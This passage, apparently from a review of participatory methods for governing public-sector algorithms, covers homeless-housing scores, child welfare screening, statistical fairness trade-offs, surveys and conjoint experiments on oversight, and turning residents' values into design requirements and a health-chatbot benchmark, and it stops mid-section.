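The county that Kuo and colleagues studied can house fewer than half of the people who need housing. It used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that included intrusive questions about sex and drugs. The program that replaced the questionnaire predicts three things that could happen to a person who stays homeless for another year: more than four emergency room visits, a stay in a mental health ward paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and a booking into jail. The program combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the waiting lists a person can join.

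Participants soon saw that these events are expensive for the county but aren't the same as harm to the person. One service provider thought the program measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people. Others said the records are misleading. For example, some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Someone who went every week and then stopped after moving into a tent may be in worse health, though the records would suggest an improvement. One county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need." A formerly homeless man described walking out of a hospital in pain after staff had searched him three times for drugs. He left untreated, so the program would have no record of treatment.

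These criticisms are specific enough to check. The county could send outreach workers to find people whose visits stopped suddenly, and compare their condition with their scores. A staff member also proposed measuring success differently, by whether people the program had served kept their homes and found decent work.

Checking would not settle everything participants raised. Some rejected ranking altogether because they believed everyone has a right to housing. Participants also disagreed about whether the program should consider race, which it does not use. A service provider asked how a system could claim to be equitable without considering race, while a homeless participant who identified as African American thought it should not matter because "everybody has their battles."

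At least once a year, staff could discuss which questions to add to the old questionnaire. The county stopped inviting such suggestions when it adopted the algorithm, and one of its workers doubted that lay people could comment on it. The interviews are good evidence that they can. One participant also learned from the interview that the program used old records and decided to send the county up-to-date medical documents, though the researchers had not asked for this.

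### Asking for a person to decide

Residents in Snohomish and Cambridgeshire wanted a person to have the final say, and several of Stapleton and colleagues' participants opposed full automation too. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is also quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government.

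In child welfare, though, the human overseeing the tool is a caseworker. Twenty-six of Stapleton and colleagues' participants did not trust the agency to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. One participant thought it unacceptable to hand the decision to a tool, but saw that letting a caseworker overrule the tool may bring the caseworker's bias back in.

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used Allegheny's records for a partial test, comparing the decisions screeners made while using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. They reported that the tool alone would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points for screeners using the tool. After the county supplied better data, the team published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities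 in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) | Gap as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |

The main result held after the correction. Screeners using the tool produced a gap less than half as large as the tool would have produced alone. But the bottom row assumes a policy the county never adopted, in which it investigates every child whom the tool rates as high risk. Investigating only children with the tool's highest rating, "mandatory", would have left a gap of 11.7 points, because the tool gave that rating to 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children.

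The top row matters more to a family wondering whether the tool has made things fairer. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after. The researchers are wary of this comparison because other things may also have changed over those years. At face value, the screeners kept the tool from widening the gap, but screeners and tool together did little to narrow it.

A smaller gap also does not show that the decisions were better. The first analysis found that the tool alone was more accurate (51.0 per cent) than screeners using it (46.5 per cent). With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the screeners, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can itself lead to the foster placement that the tool predicted, and screeners may not be trying to predict placements.

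*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, gives better evidence on what a score adds to human judgement. It found that giving child protection workers access to an algorithm's score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The proposed explanation is that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype. If that is right, removing the algorithm and leaving a person in sole charge could harm some of the families who distrust it. However, the workers in the study cared about equity, so the finding may not apply to an agency with different staff.

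*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is much more pessimistic. It examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. It also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool because somebody is nominally checking it. Allegheny looks like a counterexample, but its screeners had the advantage of hearing things from callers that the records left out, and they used their discretion to disagree with the score.

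The housing workers' county also formally had human oversight, but the workers had much less information and discretion. They did not know how the program calculated its scores, and the developers had told their supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage." They could rescore a person with a questionnaire, but one worker said "we're really not supposed to do that." The same worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Getting him any help meant filing a special request and arguing his case.

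Workers may also be afraid to disagree with a tool. A caseworker in one of Stapleton and colleagues' workshops pointed out that if a child died after a screener had ignored a high score, people would say that the tool had given a warning. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites research in which frontline workers sought a supervisor's approval before overriding scores they thought were wrong. Seeking approval may catch careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it.

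People in the housing study often wanted a human to investigate and hear the story behind the record, rather than check the score. That story might include why a person went to jail or who was threatening whom on the street. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot investigate in this way, however conscientious they are.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would also have to approve. This standard is more demanding than requiring a signature on every file, and closer to what residents seem to expect when they ask for a person to decide.

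### From remarks to rules for chatbots

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. A Google DeepMind team held eight 90-minute online focus groups with 44 Americans from four historically marginalised communities: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians. Each focus group brought together people from one community. Participants read short conversations between a user and a chatbot, rated how appropriate the replies were, and discussed their reasons. In one conversation, the chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry makes them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant wanted the chatbot to say that it couldn't tell whether the user was eligible, and to refer them to someone who could.

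Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, a participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became the rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. The researchers merged similar rules from different sessions and ended up with 38. Outside experts then compared the wording with what participants had said. The team sorted these rules, and those that developers had written for three models, into ten categories. The table shows the percentage of each set of rules that falls into each of six of these categories.

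| Category | STELA | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Participants appeared to care more than the developers about even-handedness, context and sources, and less about preventing harm. The researchers had chosen conversations about the participants' own communities and left out the most toxic ones, so bias was bound to come up but weapons might not. The results therefore don't show that these groups are unconcerned about weapons or human rights. The shares are also based on the number of rules, and a developer who covers harm in ten narrow rules may care about it no more than one who uses a single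 broad rule. The developers' lists date from 2023 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how companies instruct their models now.

The discussions are more informative than the percentages. For instance, all the rule sets include a warning against unqualified advice, but participants explained that a discouraging answer about money could put someone off higher education altogether. A test that checks only whether a chatbot gives financial advice would miss that harm.

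Later work has tried to keep participants involved for longer. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) involves community members in both collecting data and judging the answers of healthcare chatbots. Longer involvement is harder to arrange than a single focus group, as Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues found in Britain (*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, 2026). In two workshops, with eight and six participants, members of the public imagined future AI agents and built models of them from Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. A third workshop asked 43 people, including officials and AI experts, whether the resulting 14 designs were feasible. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who had made the models were not there to explain them.

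## Surveys and choice experiments on fairness, privacy and oversight

The 35 people in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops explained in detail why they distrusted child welfare scores, but a county cannot tell from them how many residents agree. In a survey, researchers can ask a thousand people the same question and count the answers, but they have to decide beforehand what to ask and, usually, which answers to allow. This is hardest for fairness, because the answers are statistical measures that few respondents have heard of, and no realistic tool can satisfy all of these measures.

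### Four measures of fairness

Suppose a county uses a program to flag families who need help in two districts of 1,000 families each. In district A, 100 families need help, and in district B, 200 do. In each district, the program finds 80 per cent of the families in need, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. The table compares the districts on four common measures.

| Measure | What has to match | District A | District B |
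|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all families flagged | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Equal hit rates | Share of families in need who are flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Equal false-alarm rates | Share of families not in need who are flagged anyway | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged families who are in need | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

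The program meets two of the measures and fails the other two. A family that needs no help is more than twice as likely to get a flag in district B as in district A, although nobody designed the program to treat B worse. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. In plain words, it is:

false-alarm rate = (families in need ÷ families not in need) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × hit rate

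If precision and hit rates are the same in both districts, the last two terms are the same too. The first term is 100 ÷ 900 in district A and 200 ÷ 800 in district B, so the false-alarm rates must differ.

The county could ask its developers to equalise false alarm rates. But if they lowered district B's rate to 2.2 per cent and kept precision at 80 per cent, the program would find only 71 of the 200 families in need there, instead of 160. Equalising selection rates would also leave out families in need. If the program flagged 100 families in each district, it would miss at least 100 families in need in district B.

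Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability rather than a flag. They set three conditions. A score should mean the same in both groups, so that about 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent in each group turn out to be in need. People in need should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people not in need. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if need is equally common in both groups. It can approximately meet them only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the program with an official would not remove the conflict.

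COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was the subject of a well-known dispute over this problem. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings are compatible. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

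Engineers can calculate the trade-offs of each measure, but they have no special authority to decide whether missing a family in need is worse than flagging one that is not in need. The answer also depends on what happens after a flag, since a false alarm does far less harm if it leads to an offer of childcare than if it leads to an investigation. These are reasons to ask residents, who would live with either kind of mistake.

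### Asking people to pick a measure

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find out which measure of fairness people already use, without teaching them any. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about skin cancer. Participants saw ten imaginary people, with colours showing race and sex, along with each person's true outcome and the predictions of two algorithms. They then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each new comparison based on earlier answers, so at most 20 were needed instead of hundreds.

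Equal selection rates fitted the choices of 80 per cent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. Most of the other participants' choices fitted none of the four measures tested. Equal selection is the only one of the four that people can judge without comparing predictions with true outcomes, so choices may have fitted it partly because it is the easiest to calculate. In a smaller trial, the researchers did the calculations for participants. Equal selection then fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only nine of 20, less than half, in the cancer scenario. The paper nevertheless treats this as confirmation.

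Later studies suggest otherwise. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 people a hypothetical medical scenario and found that participants did not equate fairness with equal selection rates. Their judgements also depended on what they believed had caused a gap between groups. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), participants judged a medical prediction tool. For race, their answers implied a weight of 0.44 on equal error rates, 0.42 on a measure close to equal precision and only 0.14 on equal selection. For gender, the three weights were much closer together, at 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29. If an agency had written equal selection into a benchmark in 2019 because "the public" preferred it, it would have based that decision on only one way of asking people.

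*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises the more basic objection that such research assumes people are good judges of what is fair. An agency can use a survey to learn which tool residents would tolerate, but not whether that tool is fair to the people it flags.

Cheng and colleagues asked about the measures directly, in 90-minute interviews with four parents and eight people from university social work programmes. Participants looked at invented cases based on Allegheny County's child welfare data, then said whether a fair tool should ignore a characteristic such as race, flag equal shares of each group, or be equally accurate for each group, meaning equal hit rates and false-alarm rates. They answered separately for the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the sex of the alleged perpetrator.

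Equal accuracy had the most support, with eight of the 12 participants favouring it for every characteristic. Support for equal shares averaged 43 per cent but ranged from three of 12 for the child's age to seven of 12 for the child's sex. Several participants thought that younger children were at higher risk because they cannot easily say what is happening to them, and that a fair tool would therefore flag more of them. Support for ignoring a characteristic averaged 42 per cent. One participant wanted the tool to ignore race because having that information would let in "systemic racism", while another wanted the tool to use race to correct for past discrimination.

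The conversations were more informative than the counts. One participant supported equal accuracy and another opposed it, but both said that nobody should lower the accuracy for one group to match another. A questionnaire would have recorded them as disagreeing. Participants also interpreted the questions differently. Some thought they were being asked whether equal rates would be enough to make a tool fair, some whether a fair tool must have equal rates, and others whether someone should force the tool to produce them. Surveying a thousand people instead of 12 would have made the percentages more precise but no easier to interpret.

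Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child the tool should prioritise. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. Ten or more agreed on five pairs. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people put the younger child first and five treated the children equally. Some researchers train models on choices like these, but a model of the group's judgement would have to produce an answer here that almost half the group rejected.

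### Ranking and negotiating measures

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) taught people about fairness measures before having them negotiate. The 18 participants had no background in AI, and the model they considered rates people's credit as good or bad. In a one-hour session, each participant explored eight measures with interactive charts and could click on a figure to see the individual applicants behind it. They ranked their top three measures and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The researchers then split people with similar preferences across teams of six, so that each team would have disagreements to resolve, and asked each team for a unanimous decision.

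The individual rankings had no common favourite. Two people named two favourites each, so the 18 participants gave 20 first choices:

| Measure | What it requires | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as their type of job | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same decision if only the applicant's sex, age or foreign-worker status were different | 6 |
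| Consistency | Similar decisions for similar applicants | 5 |
| Equal hit rates | As in the example of the two districts | 1 |
| Equal hit rates and false-alarm rates | As in the example of the two districts | 1 |

Nobody put plain equal selection rates first, although that measure had fitted most participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study. The three most popular measures were not among the four in that earlier study, so its participants could not have shown a preference for them. This is the main weakness of offering a fixed list of measures. *I think this is fair* (2025) reduced this problem by letting people define their own measure. They chose this option 28 times, more often than any ready-made measure except counterfactual fairness, chosen 31 times.

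Popular measures can still miss the unfairness people have in mind. One participant in Luo and colleagues' study pointed out that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing only people with the same history could hide a disadvantage for the young. Another noticed that changing an applicant's age or sex on the form hardly altered the model's decisions, although its results differed between age groups. A lender could therefore pass the counterfactual test while refusing young people more often because of their short credit histories.

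All three teams reached agreement by combining measures. The first eliminated unpopular options by vote until it was split three to three. It then decided to check the whole system with conditional statistical parity, and to use counterfactual fairness to review a case if someone complained. In the second team, members justified their choices in turn and nobody changed their mind, so they adopted three measures together. The third team had five members because one person did not attend, and a few people dominated its debate. It chose the same two measures as the first team but gave counterfactual fairness priority.

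These agreements would be hard to turn into a design benchmark because a system can pass one measure and fail another. The first team came closest to dealing with this by giving each measure a separate purpose. The teams had to agree on measures but not on thresholds, and individuals had differed widely on thresholds. Some would accept no gap between groups, while one would accept a gap of 30 percentage points.

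Discussion improved people's understanding. One participant realised only in the team session how complicated it is to decide which applicants count as similar. But eight of the 18 participants had found the charts mentally demanding, even with an hour to explore them and a researcher present. People answering an online questionnaire alone have much less help.

### Who may know what

Privacy surveys start instead from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which people gave the information. A full description of an information flow specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition on which it passes. Changing only the recipient can make sharing inappropriate. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about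 depression in confidence expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

The theory helps explain why people crossing a public plaza objected to a camera that showed them to office workers. Anyone in the plaza could already see them, but the camera added new recipients whom they could not see in return, and nobody had asked for their consent.

In a vignette survey, researchers write a sentence with a blank for each of the five parts, then fill the blanks with different senders, recipients, people, types of information and conditions. One version might be "A school gives the county's screening program a pupil's attendance record, if a parent has agreed." Four senders, four recipients, five types of information and three conditions would make 240 sentences about pupils alone. Each respondent rates how acceptable each sentence is in a random selection. Because the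 parts vary independently, the researchers can work out how much difference a parent's consent makes, and whether it matters more for health records than for attendance.

Engineers can use these results more directly than most survey findings. If most people accept a transfer to a school counsellor but reject the same transfer to a child welfare agency, the county can write an access rule that permits the first and blocks the second. Someone must still decide how much disapproval is enough to block a transfer, just as the Los Angeles County team had to turn its survey of residents into requirements for the wildfire tool. A survey of expectations can also reflect resignation, because people who are used to companies selling their data may rate a sale as normal without thinking it right.

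*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures on how views of privacy change with the setting, though its 2025 survey of 777 Americans did not use the five-part method. Each participant considered an automated system for decisions about either insurance premiums, jobs, prison sentences or mortgage rates. Some had to choose between reducing bias and reducing a privacy risk. In one version, the risk was that an employee could find out whether a particular person's sensitive data had been used to train the system.

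In the job scenario, 76 per cent preferred to reduce bias, as did 63 per cent in the prison scenario. In the mortgage scenario, 60 per cent preferred to protect privacy, as did a majority in the insurance scenario. A single rule that always put either reducing bias or protecting privacy first would therefore have gone against most people in at least two scenarios.

It's not clear that the setting caused the difference, because the sensitive information also changed. The job scenario involved a criminal background, and the insurance scenario involved mental health problems. People may think that mental health deserves more protection than a criminal record in any setting. A vignette survey could separate these explanations by asking about both types of information in both settings.

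The same participants also chose between fairness and accuracy. Between 68 and 80 per cent favoured accuracy, depending on the scenario. The examples may explain the apparent contradiction with the concern about bias in the interviews. The biased system "strongly favors brunettes", a form of bias that has harmed few people, while the alternative with no favouritism came with a "highly incorrect" result, which few people would want. Bosri and colleagues also found that participants regarded unfair results as inaccurate, so some may have chosen accuracy as a way of getting fairness.

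Privacy and fairness conflict when an agency wants to test for bias, because it cannot compare error rates for different racial groups unless somebody knows people's race. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a survey of 795 people about donating personal data, protected by a cryptographic method, to check hiring systems. The researchers explained the background and then asked three questions to test whether people understood it. Each question had two possible answers, so someone guessing had a one in eight chance of getting all three right. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which people explain fairness measures in their own words and work out how a change in one result would affect an overall score.

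### Choosing between whole systems

A conjoint experiment makes people weigh accuracy, fairness, privacy and human control against each other. If asked about them separately, nearly everyone will say an AI system should have all four. The researcher lists several features of a system and the forms each can take, and a computer combines them at random. A respondent might have to choose between a system in which AI decides alone but rarely makes mistakes and one in which a person decides but mistakes are common. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare how often people choose systems with and without a right of appeal, while differences in the other features average out.

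Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) used an early and simpler version in *AI-Ethics by Design*. In March 2021, they asked people in Germany about an AI system that detects tax fraud. All respondents rated the same eight cards from 1 to 7. Ticks and crosses on each card showed which of seven principles the system met.

Among the 1,099 people whose answers the researchers analysed, clear responsibility for mistakes raised the rating most, by 0.8 points on average. Fairness, security and privacy each added 0.66 points, accuracy 0.64 and explanations 0.57. Respondents thus seemed to want all of these about equally, but this was true of fewer than a third of them. The researchers sorted respondents into five groups with similar preferences:

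- 31 per cent wanted all the principles about equally.
- 24 per cent hardly cared which principles the system met.
- 15 per cent cared mainly about privacy, security and responsibility.
- 15 per cent cared mainly about fairness, accuracy and responsibility.
- 14 per cent cared mainly about having a human in control.

The average is especially misleading on human oversight. A tick for "no human supervision" raised the average rating by 0.32 points, perhaps because people expected a machine to be less biased than a tax official, but this average doesn't show that 14 per cent strongly opposed it. The finding is also somewhat uncertain because the paper sometimes calls the same feature "limited machine autonomy", which suggests the opposite. The number of groups was partly the researchers' choice, as 11 would also have fitted the data. They also left out 104 people who gave every card the same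 rating, some of whom may have disliked every version of the system.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a full conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The table shows how much each improvement to a system raised the chance that a person would choose it.

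| Improvement | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human will review a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
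| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

These job seekers valued adding a human about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They put much less value on an independent audit, which gives an individual applicant nothing to use. These values are averages over strong and weak preferences, so a minority that cares a great deal can outweigh a majority that mildly disagrees, and the averages don't necessarily show what most of them would choose.

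Wang and colleagues also tested why people want these protections. People may want a human to decide because they want fewer mistakes, or because they want somebody to listen and answer for the result. If they value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more to them when a system wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10 per cent. But the value of an appeal, of a human from the start and of an audit each changed by less than five points, which the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. A human decision-maker was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest.

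This is good evidence against the idea that people want human involvement only to catch errors, but weaker evidence that they want it in order to be respected or heard. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, respondents may have doubted that appeals would work at an employer whose system makes so many mistakes. They may also have assumed that an employer who offers appeals makes fewer mistakes than stated.

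Another result suggests that some respondents did not think their choices through. When AI screens applicants first, no human reads the applications it rejects, so the human who reviews the rest cannot correct wrongful rejections. Respondents still valued this arrangement only three points less than one in which a human decides every case, and the difference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. The average payment and hourly rate imply that respondents spent about five minutes on the whole survey, which included eight comparisons of six features each. An employer who relied on the headline result could add a human reviewer at the end of an automated process without helping the applicants it rejects.

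How much people want a human to decide also depends on what is being decided. Bosri and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be for employees or an automated system to make the assessment. For jobs, 75.8 per cent found assessment by employees acceptable and 44.3 per cent found automated assessment acceptable. The figures were 72.5 and 46.2 per cent for mortgages, and 45.7 and 32.9 per cent for prison sentences. For insurance there was almost no difference, at 49 and 48 per cent.

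Participants' written comments help explain these figures. Some said that a person can recognise social skills in a job applicant, or see why a young adult or an immigrant has a short credit history. Others worried about an employee's prejudices, bad mood or pressure to meet quotas. A county that wants to satisfy both groups has to name a human decision-maker and specify what that person may consider and how someone will check for prejudice.

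### Choosing within a budget

Wang and colleagues' respondents could have a human reviewer, an appeal and an audit without giving anything up, but a real agency has to pay for them. Participatory value evaluation makes people face such limits. As TU Delft describes it, participants see a choice facing the government, the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and any restrictions, such as a fixed budget. They say what they would advise the government to do and explain why.

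The method began as an alternative to standard cost-benefit analysis. TU Delft's *PVE as a policy evaluation instrument* explains that the standard approach values a project's effects by what people would pay for them from their private income. This is a poor guide to oversight of public systems, because what a benefit claimant could afford to pay for a human reviewer has little bearing on how much the county should spend on reviewers for everyone.

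Residents of two Dutch areas have used the method to advise on energy, and it would also suit AI oversight. For example, a county might have $500,000 to improve its program for screening benefit claims. Having an official read every refusal would cost $350,000, an appeals office $200,000, better data to reduce errors $250,000 and a yearly bias audit $80,000. Residents could afford the official and the audit, or the appeals office and the better data, but not the official and the appeals office. Their choices would show which protections they would give up, which a survey can't show if it lets them choose all four.

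In a survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, participants divided 100 points, rather than money, among six energy policies and could give a written reason for each policy they supported, according to *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024). The organisers had developed the six options in consultation with 45 citizens. This is a sensible way to improve a fixed list of options, because residents have some influence on it before the large survey begins.

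Giving people a budget does not guarantee that they will think about costs. In the Utrecht Noordoost district, residents used the method to advise on replacing their heating systems. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) reports that ideals such as freedom of choice and togetherness seemed to matter more to respondents than cost. The survey was open to everyone in the district, and the organisers distributed flyers door to door in areas with few responses. Even if many people answer an open survey, they may be unusual in how much they care about the subject.

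The written reasons supply some of what a questionnaire leaves out, but someone has to read and classify them. The researchers in Súdwest-Fryslân labelled each reason with the values it expressed. To demonstrate their method, they analysed only values that came up at least 250 times. A county that applied the same cut-off to a survey on benefit screening would miss a concern raised by 100 residents, even if they were the people whose claims the program had refused.

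## Design studies that turn residents' statements into benchmarks

The researchers in Súdwest-Fryslân labelled residents' reasons with values, but a programmer cannot tell from such labels what to build, nor an auditor what to count. For that, someone has to turn a resident's statement into a criterion and the criterion into a design requirement, then add a measure, a threshold and a consequence for missing the threshold. Design researchers have worked mostly on the early steps.

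### Values, norms and requirements

The best-known tool for these early steps is the values hierarchy of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. Values such as privacy are at the top. Norms are in the middle and, roughly like criteria, spell out what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough to build from. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) reports one of Van de Poel's examples, a hen house. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that hens have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

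Designers cannot deduce the requirement of 450 square centimetres from the value of animal welfare. As *Designing for Human Rights in AI* explains, they adopt each lower level "for the sake of" the one above, which involves judgement about the setting. The area is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, so someone who cares about hens could accept the value and the norm but still reject the requirement.

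Someone has to decide what a value means before writing norms for it. Van de Poel uses a health app to show how this decision changes the design. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, users need to be able to choose who sees which data and change those choices later. If it means contextual integrity, the theory behind the vignette surveys, designers have to establish the norms for sharing health data beforehand and build them into the app. A resident who says only that privacy matters could mean any of these, and a designer who doesn't ask which one will be choosing for the resident.

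Van de Poel proposes that stakeholders deliberate together about this choice, so that designers or their clients don't make it alone. Van de Poel also thinks stakeholders' answers should be examined, since some people consider it important to discriminate. After deliberating, stakeholders may agree on requirements even if they disagree about the values behind them, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

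Residents who agree that an official should read every refusal may still want an audit to count different things if their reasons for agreeing differ.

### From a privacy worry to a delete button

The Los Angeles County study, *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, covers the first three steps for a wildfire app that nobody has built. Residents would photograph the outside of their homes, and the app would combine the photos with satellite images, weather data and fire history to produce a risk score and advice. No model existed when the researchers collected their data, from December 2025 to mid-March 2026. Participants instead saw eight mocked-up screens, including an invented score of 72 out of 100, give or take 10 points. The researchers consulted residents this early so that their concerns could still affect what the app does and what data it collects.

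Thirty residents answered a survey. Seven of them did so during a 90-minute online town hall, which alternated presentations, discussions and parts of the survey, and the other 23 after watching a recording of the presentations. The researchers then drew up what they call the AI Value Map in five steps:

1. They looked for related patterns in the survey answers, written comments and town hall discussions.
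2. They grouped these patterns into "value dimensions".
3. They summarised what participants had said about each dimension.
4. They wrote one or more design requirements for it.
5. They noted what might happen if designers ignored the requirements.

The map has nine dimensions: preparedness, residents' power to act on advice, explanation of the score, guidance on taking photos, changing conditions such as wind, reasons to keep using the app, fairness across neighbourhoods, trust and insurance, and privacy. Some of these are closer to practical needs than to values.

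For the privacy dimension, 28 people ticked their concerns on a list. Eighteen (64.3 per cent) ticked privacy or data security, and 11 ticked how the app would use their photos. One person wrote, "Maybe selling my info to insurance companies." From these answers the researchers derived three requirements: a clear explanation before any upload, controls for deleting photos and results, and no sharing without separate consent. The table takes these requirements through to the last of the six steps. The study has no measure, threshold or consequence, so the last three rows are invented.

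| Step | Privacy in the wildfire app | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 18 of 28 tick privacy or data security, and one fears a sale to insurers. | Residents, mostly from the researchers' list |
| Criterion | Residents control their photos and results. | The researchers |
| Requirement | Residents can view and permanently delete their data. The app shares nothing with third parties unless they opt in. | The researchers |
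| Measure | Testers delete 200 photos and search every server and backup for them 30 days later. | Nobody yet |
| Threshold | They find none. | Nobody yet |
| Consequence | The developer stops accepting photos until it has fixed the fault. | Nobody yet |

The researchers treated privacy as control, but 18 ticks do not show that participants meant control. Someone who wanted secrecy might ask for the app to analyse photos on the phone without uploading them. Someone else might want to keep insurers out altogether, because an insurer could make the report a condition of cover, leaving residents little choice about opting in. The researchers allowed exports to insurers because some participants hoped to use the app to maintain their homes well enough that insurers would not refuse to renew their policies.

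The delete button is also available only to the person who uploads a photo. Participants thought a fair score should reflect how well neighbours maintain their property and what grows there. To do this, an app would need information about neighbours who had never consented, and the map gives them no controls.

The sample is a more serious limitation. The fires of January 2025 in Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades prompted the study, but no respondent lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, and only three lived in Pasadena. Twenty-five of the 30 had never experienced a wildfire evacuation or damage to their property. People who have made an insurance claim after a fire may see the insurer question differently. The researchers call the requirements provisional and plan to involve more people from the three communities.

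Without thresholds, a developer could claim to have met most of these requirements. On fairness, for example, the map requires tests across neighbourhoods and housing types before anybody calls the app fair, but it doesn't specify how large a gap in performance would be too large, so the developer could choose the limit after seeing the results. Participants' ratings don't help set that limit, because 76.7 per cent rated the app somewhat or very fair before there was anything to test.

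### A benchmark for health chatbots

Samiksha, the Indian project described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, goes as far as producing scores. In the summer of 2025, researchers from Microsoft and two partner organisations interviewed representatives of five community health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The researchers asked what people want to know and what makes an answer good or bad. They sorted the topics into eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older relatives.

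Fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One was whether papaya leaves really help against dengue. In another, a woman has had a Caesarean, her relatives say it is time for a second child, and she asks about the risks of a normal delivery. Many medical benchmarks consist of translated exam questions, which would be unlikely to include a detail like the relatives' expectations.

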